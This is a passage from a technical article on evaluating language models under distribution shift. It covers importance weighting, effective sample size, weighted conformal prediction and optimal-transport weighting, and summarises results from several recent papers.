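by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let T be the region that a classifier labels "deployment". If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both populations, then q(T) = 0.95 and p(T) = 0.05, and the effective share is at most 5.5%. An almost perfect classifier and an effective share near 100% can't both describe the real populations.

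*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) notes that a large effective sample size shows only that the weights are not strongly concentrated. Elvira and colleagues give the extreme example of a sample that consists of one point copied n times with equal weights. Its effective sample size is n, even if the point lies where the target distribution has little mass.

### Overfitting could give the same numbers

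Afrin and Shihab conclude that the tasks barely overlap when represented by their words, and make no claim about other representations. But they didn't use cross-fitting, so they weighted the 24 questions with a classifier that had been trained on them. They also don't say whether they measured its AUC on held-out questions. With 40 texts and many more word features, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups it was trained on.

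The same pattern can appear with no shift. Suppose no two of the 40 questions share a word, and someone randomly labels 24 of them "training" and the rest "deployment". With the penalty that Afrin and Shihab used and the usual software conventions, logistic regression gives every training question a 0.32 probability of coming from deployment and every deployment question 0.52. The AUC on these questions is 1.0, and the effective sample size is 24 out of 24. On new questions that share no words with these, the AUC would be 0.5.

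Real questions from the same task share words, and a programming exercise is easy to tell from a mathematics problem, so some of the separation is surely real. That is less obvious when both tasks consist of yes-or-no questions. With so few texts, the penalty also makes probabilities as small as 0.001 unlikely, so the actual weights were probably moderate before rescaling, and nearly equal partly because of the penalty. Measuring the AUC on held-out questions would help to distinguish overfitting from a real lack of overlap.

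### Another evaluation with a high effective sample size

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they compared five versions of an assistant on 4,961 prompts. They estimated how well one version would do from another version's logged responses, weighting each response by its probability under the first version divided by its probability under the second. The raw weights had an effective share below 1%, and stabilizing them raised it above 80%. But the weighted estimates put two versions in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing.

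Landesberg and Narayan explain this by a limit on precision. For a region T of responses typical of the new version,

standard error ≥ σ · q(T)/√(n·p(T)) · √(1 + χ²)

where σ is the smallest noise in the ratings within T, and χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions inside T. Only about n·p(T) logged responses fall in the region, and uneven weights there reduce their value further. They defined T to contain 90% of the new version's responses, and for versions that really differed it contained only 19% to 49% of the logged ones.

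By the inequality above, exact weights would then have an effective share of at most 23% to 60%, so a share above 80% means the stabilized weights were no longer the density ratio. The raw weights were unreliable too. Their effective share was 26% for a version identical to the logged one, where every weight should be 1.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend measuring p(T) and advise against relying on logged responses when it is below 70%. New responses are easy to generate, so they had each version answer the prompts again and scored the answers with a judge calibrated on a small labelled sample. This method ranked pairs of versions correctly 94% of the time. They also checked the calibration against a few labels on each version's responses, and it failed for a version built to be unhelpful.

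### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a set of labels chosen to contain the correct one with, say, 90% probability. The developer scores how badly each label fits, for example as 1 minus the model's probability for it. With 99 labelled calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score among their correct labels. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the distribution hasn't shifted, the score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

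Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Weighted conformal prediction gives the score of calibration example i the share

w(xᵢ)/(Σ w(xₖ) + w(x))

of the total, and assigns the new input's own share, w(x)/(Σ w(xₖ) + w(x)), to an infinitely bad score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 90%. *KMM-CP* restates the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues from 2019 that this gives the intended coverage under covariate shift. It requires the exact ratio, and training must cover deployment.

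If the new input's share exceeds 10%, no finite threshold reaches 90%, so the set contains every label. In the invented example, a deployment question with a probability of 0.999 has a weight of about 1,500, while 24 training weights like those in the table add up to 0.04. The set would be useless, but it would correctly reflect the lack of overlap. Rescaling the training weights alone would hide this problem, whereas this method compares them with the new input's weight.

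The coverage guarantee weakens when the weights are estimated. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, attribute the resulting undercoverage to overfitting in the estimated density ratio and to a noisy threshold. They clip the ratio during least-squares fitting and set the target coverage slightly above 90%, estimating the extra margin from the data.

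*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) tests several versions on eight language-model judges and seven of the tasks. The label is whether an answer is correct, so a prediction set containing both labels is uninformative. The table averages results over 336 transfers between tasks, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Weights | Coverage | Average set size | Transfers below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
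| Domain classifier | 90.0% | 1.65 | 112 |
| Ratio on three groups of texts | 95.1% | 1.84 | 59 |
| CS-WCP | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |

The third method divides the texts into three clusters and weights each cluster by its share in deployment divided by its share in training, much as Mandoline does with slices. CS-WCP puts a confidence interval around every share and includes a label if any set of weights compatible with those intervals would include it. The intervals account for uncertainty in the shares, but not for a shift within a cluster or a change in how the labels depend on the inputs.

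The higher coverage came mostly from larger sets. Choosing sets at random would give 96.2% coverage with an average size of 1.92, only slightly larger than CS-WCP's 1.87. With a target of 92.5% coverage, the simpler group method did slightly better than CS-WCP, reaching 97.0% coverage with an average size of 1.89.

### Weights on embedded prompts

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio on sentence embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A domain classifier on the embeddings supplies the weights. A new prompt's weight, w(x), can still be so large that the prediction set contains every label, so the method replaces w(x) with a fixed value λ, by default the largest weight among the calibration examples.

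The share assigned to the infinitely bad score is then between 1/(ESS + 1) and 1/(√ESS + 1), where ESS is the effective sample size. If ESS is at least 81, this share can't exceed 10%, so a 90% threshold is always finite. Uneven weights lower ESS and tend to make the sets larger.

The replacement also removes the warning that weighted conformal prediction gives when there is no overlap. Lin and colleagues write that their method becomes more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, but with the default λ the scale of the weights cancels. If every weight is 0.001, the threshold is exactly the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. The judges' nearly equal weights would therefore produce almost no correction here too.

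The experiments used six-option multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Lin and colleagues calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 language models. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and for several models it did so on more than half. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model, with modestly larger sets. The gains were greatest where ordinary coverage was worst, so the weighted method did more than enlarge every set by the same amount. The main comparison was with ordinary conformal prediction, and the experiments don't show whether aiming for more than 90% coverage would have worked as well.

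The method doesn't use w(x), but it needs the model's scores to behave similarly on prompts with similar embeddings. Lin and colleagues proved that coverage is at least 90% minus a gap, which is small if the heavily weighted calibration prompts are close to the new prompt and the distribution of scores changes smoothly between them. The developer can measure the distances, but needs labels to check the smoothness in deployment.

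### Optimal transport instead of a ratio

Ratios are even harder to estimate for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a new model gives each token of an old model's responses about 5% less probability than the old model did. A typical 400-token response then has a weight of about exp(−20), or two in a billion. Nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, but a rare response can have an enormous weight. Many companies also don't reveal token probabilities.

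In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) estimate a new model's average human rating from ratings of an older model's responses, without using a density ratio. The new model's responses are unlabelled. They embed every prompt and response, then use optimal transport to weight the old responses. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and minimise the total distance needed to move the weighted old responses onto the new ones, with each distance multiplied by the amount of weight moved. In the basic form, each new response gives an equal share of weight to the nearest old response. Xiang and colleagues smooth this solution to make it easier to compute.

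The final estimate has the doubly robust form: the judge's average rating of the new responses, plus the weighted average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the old ones. The experiment estimated how often people prefer a model's responses to those of a group of other models, using a judge that combined five small language models. The table gives the estimates' average error, in percentage points, for different ways of weighting the same judge's errors.

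| Data and new model | Domain-classifier weights | Equal weights | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Claude and human responses | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

Domain-classifier weights again did little better than equal weights, and did slightly worse in two rows. Optimal transport had the lowest error throughout, but the results depend on the embedding. These results use embeddings compressed to 128 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, hardly better than the 8.0 points from equal weights, while the error for GPT-4 stayed at 4.9.

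Optimal transport also did much better than weighting in a simulation with exact density ratios. At the smallest shift, its average error was 0.24, against 0.96 for the doubly robust estimate. That shift was about two standard deviations, which leaves an effective share of 1.8% by the earlier formula. The test favoured optimal transport, though, because its embedding contained exactly the two quantities that determined the rating.

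The method assumes that old responses exist near every new one in the embedding space, and that the judge's error changes smoothly there. Under these and some further conditions, Xiang and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as

N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d₀) + N^(−1/d)

for n rated old responses and N new ones. Here d is the number of dimensions of the embedding and d₀ measures how many the old responses effectively fill. They estimated d₀ at 24 to 29. At d₀ = 24, halving the middle term would take about 17 million times as many rated responses, so the theorem says little about samples of ordinary size. A second theorem shows that the method also works with poor weights if the judge itself is accurate.

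Because the weights always sum to 1, a new response far from every old one still adds its weight to the nearest. This gap can be detected from the distances, but not from the weights alone. Xiang and colleagues compared each new response's distance to the nearest old response with its distance to the nearest other new response. On Chatbot Arena, the two distances were about equal. On RewardBench 2, the nearest old response was on average nearly six times as far away as the nearest other new one, and it was more than twice as far for 94% of the new responses. The method's errors were also larger on RewardBench 2.
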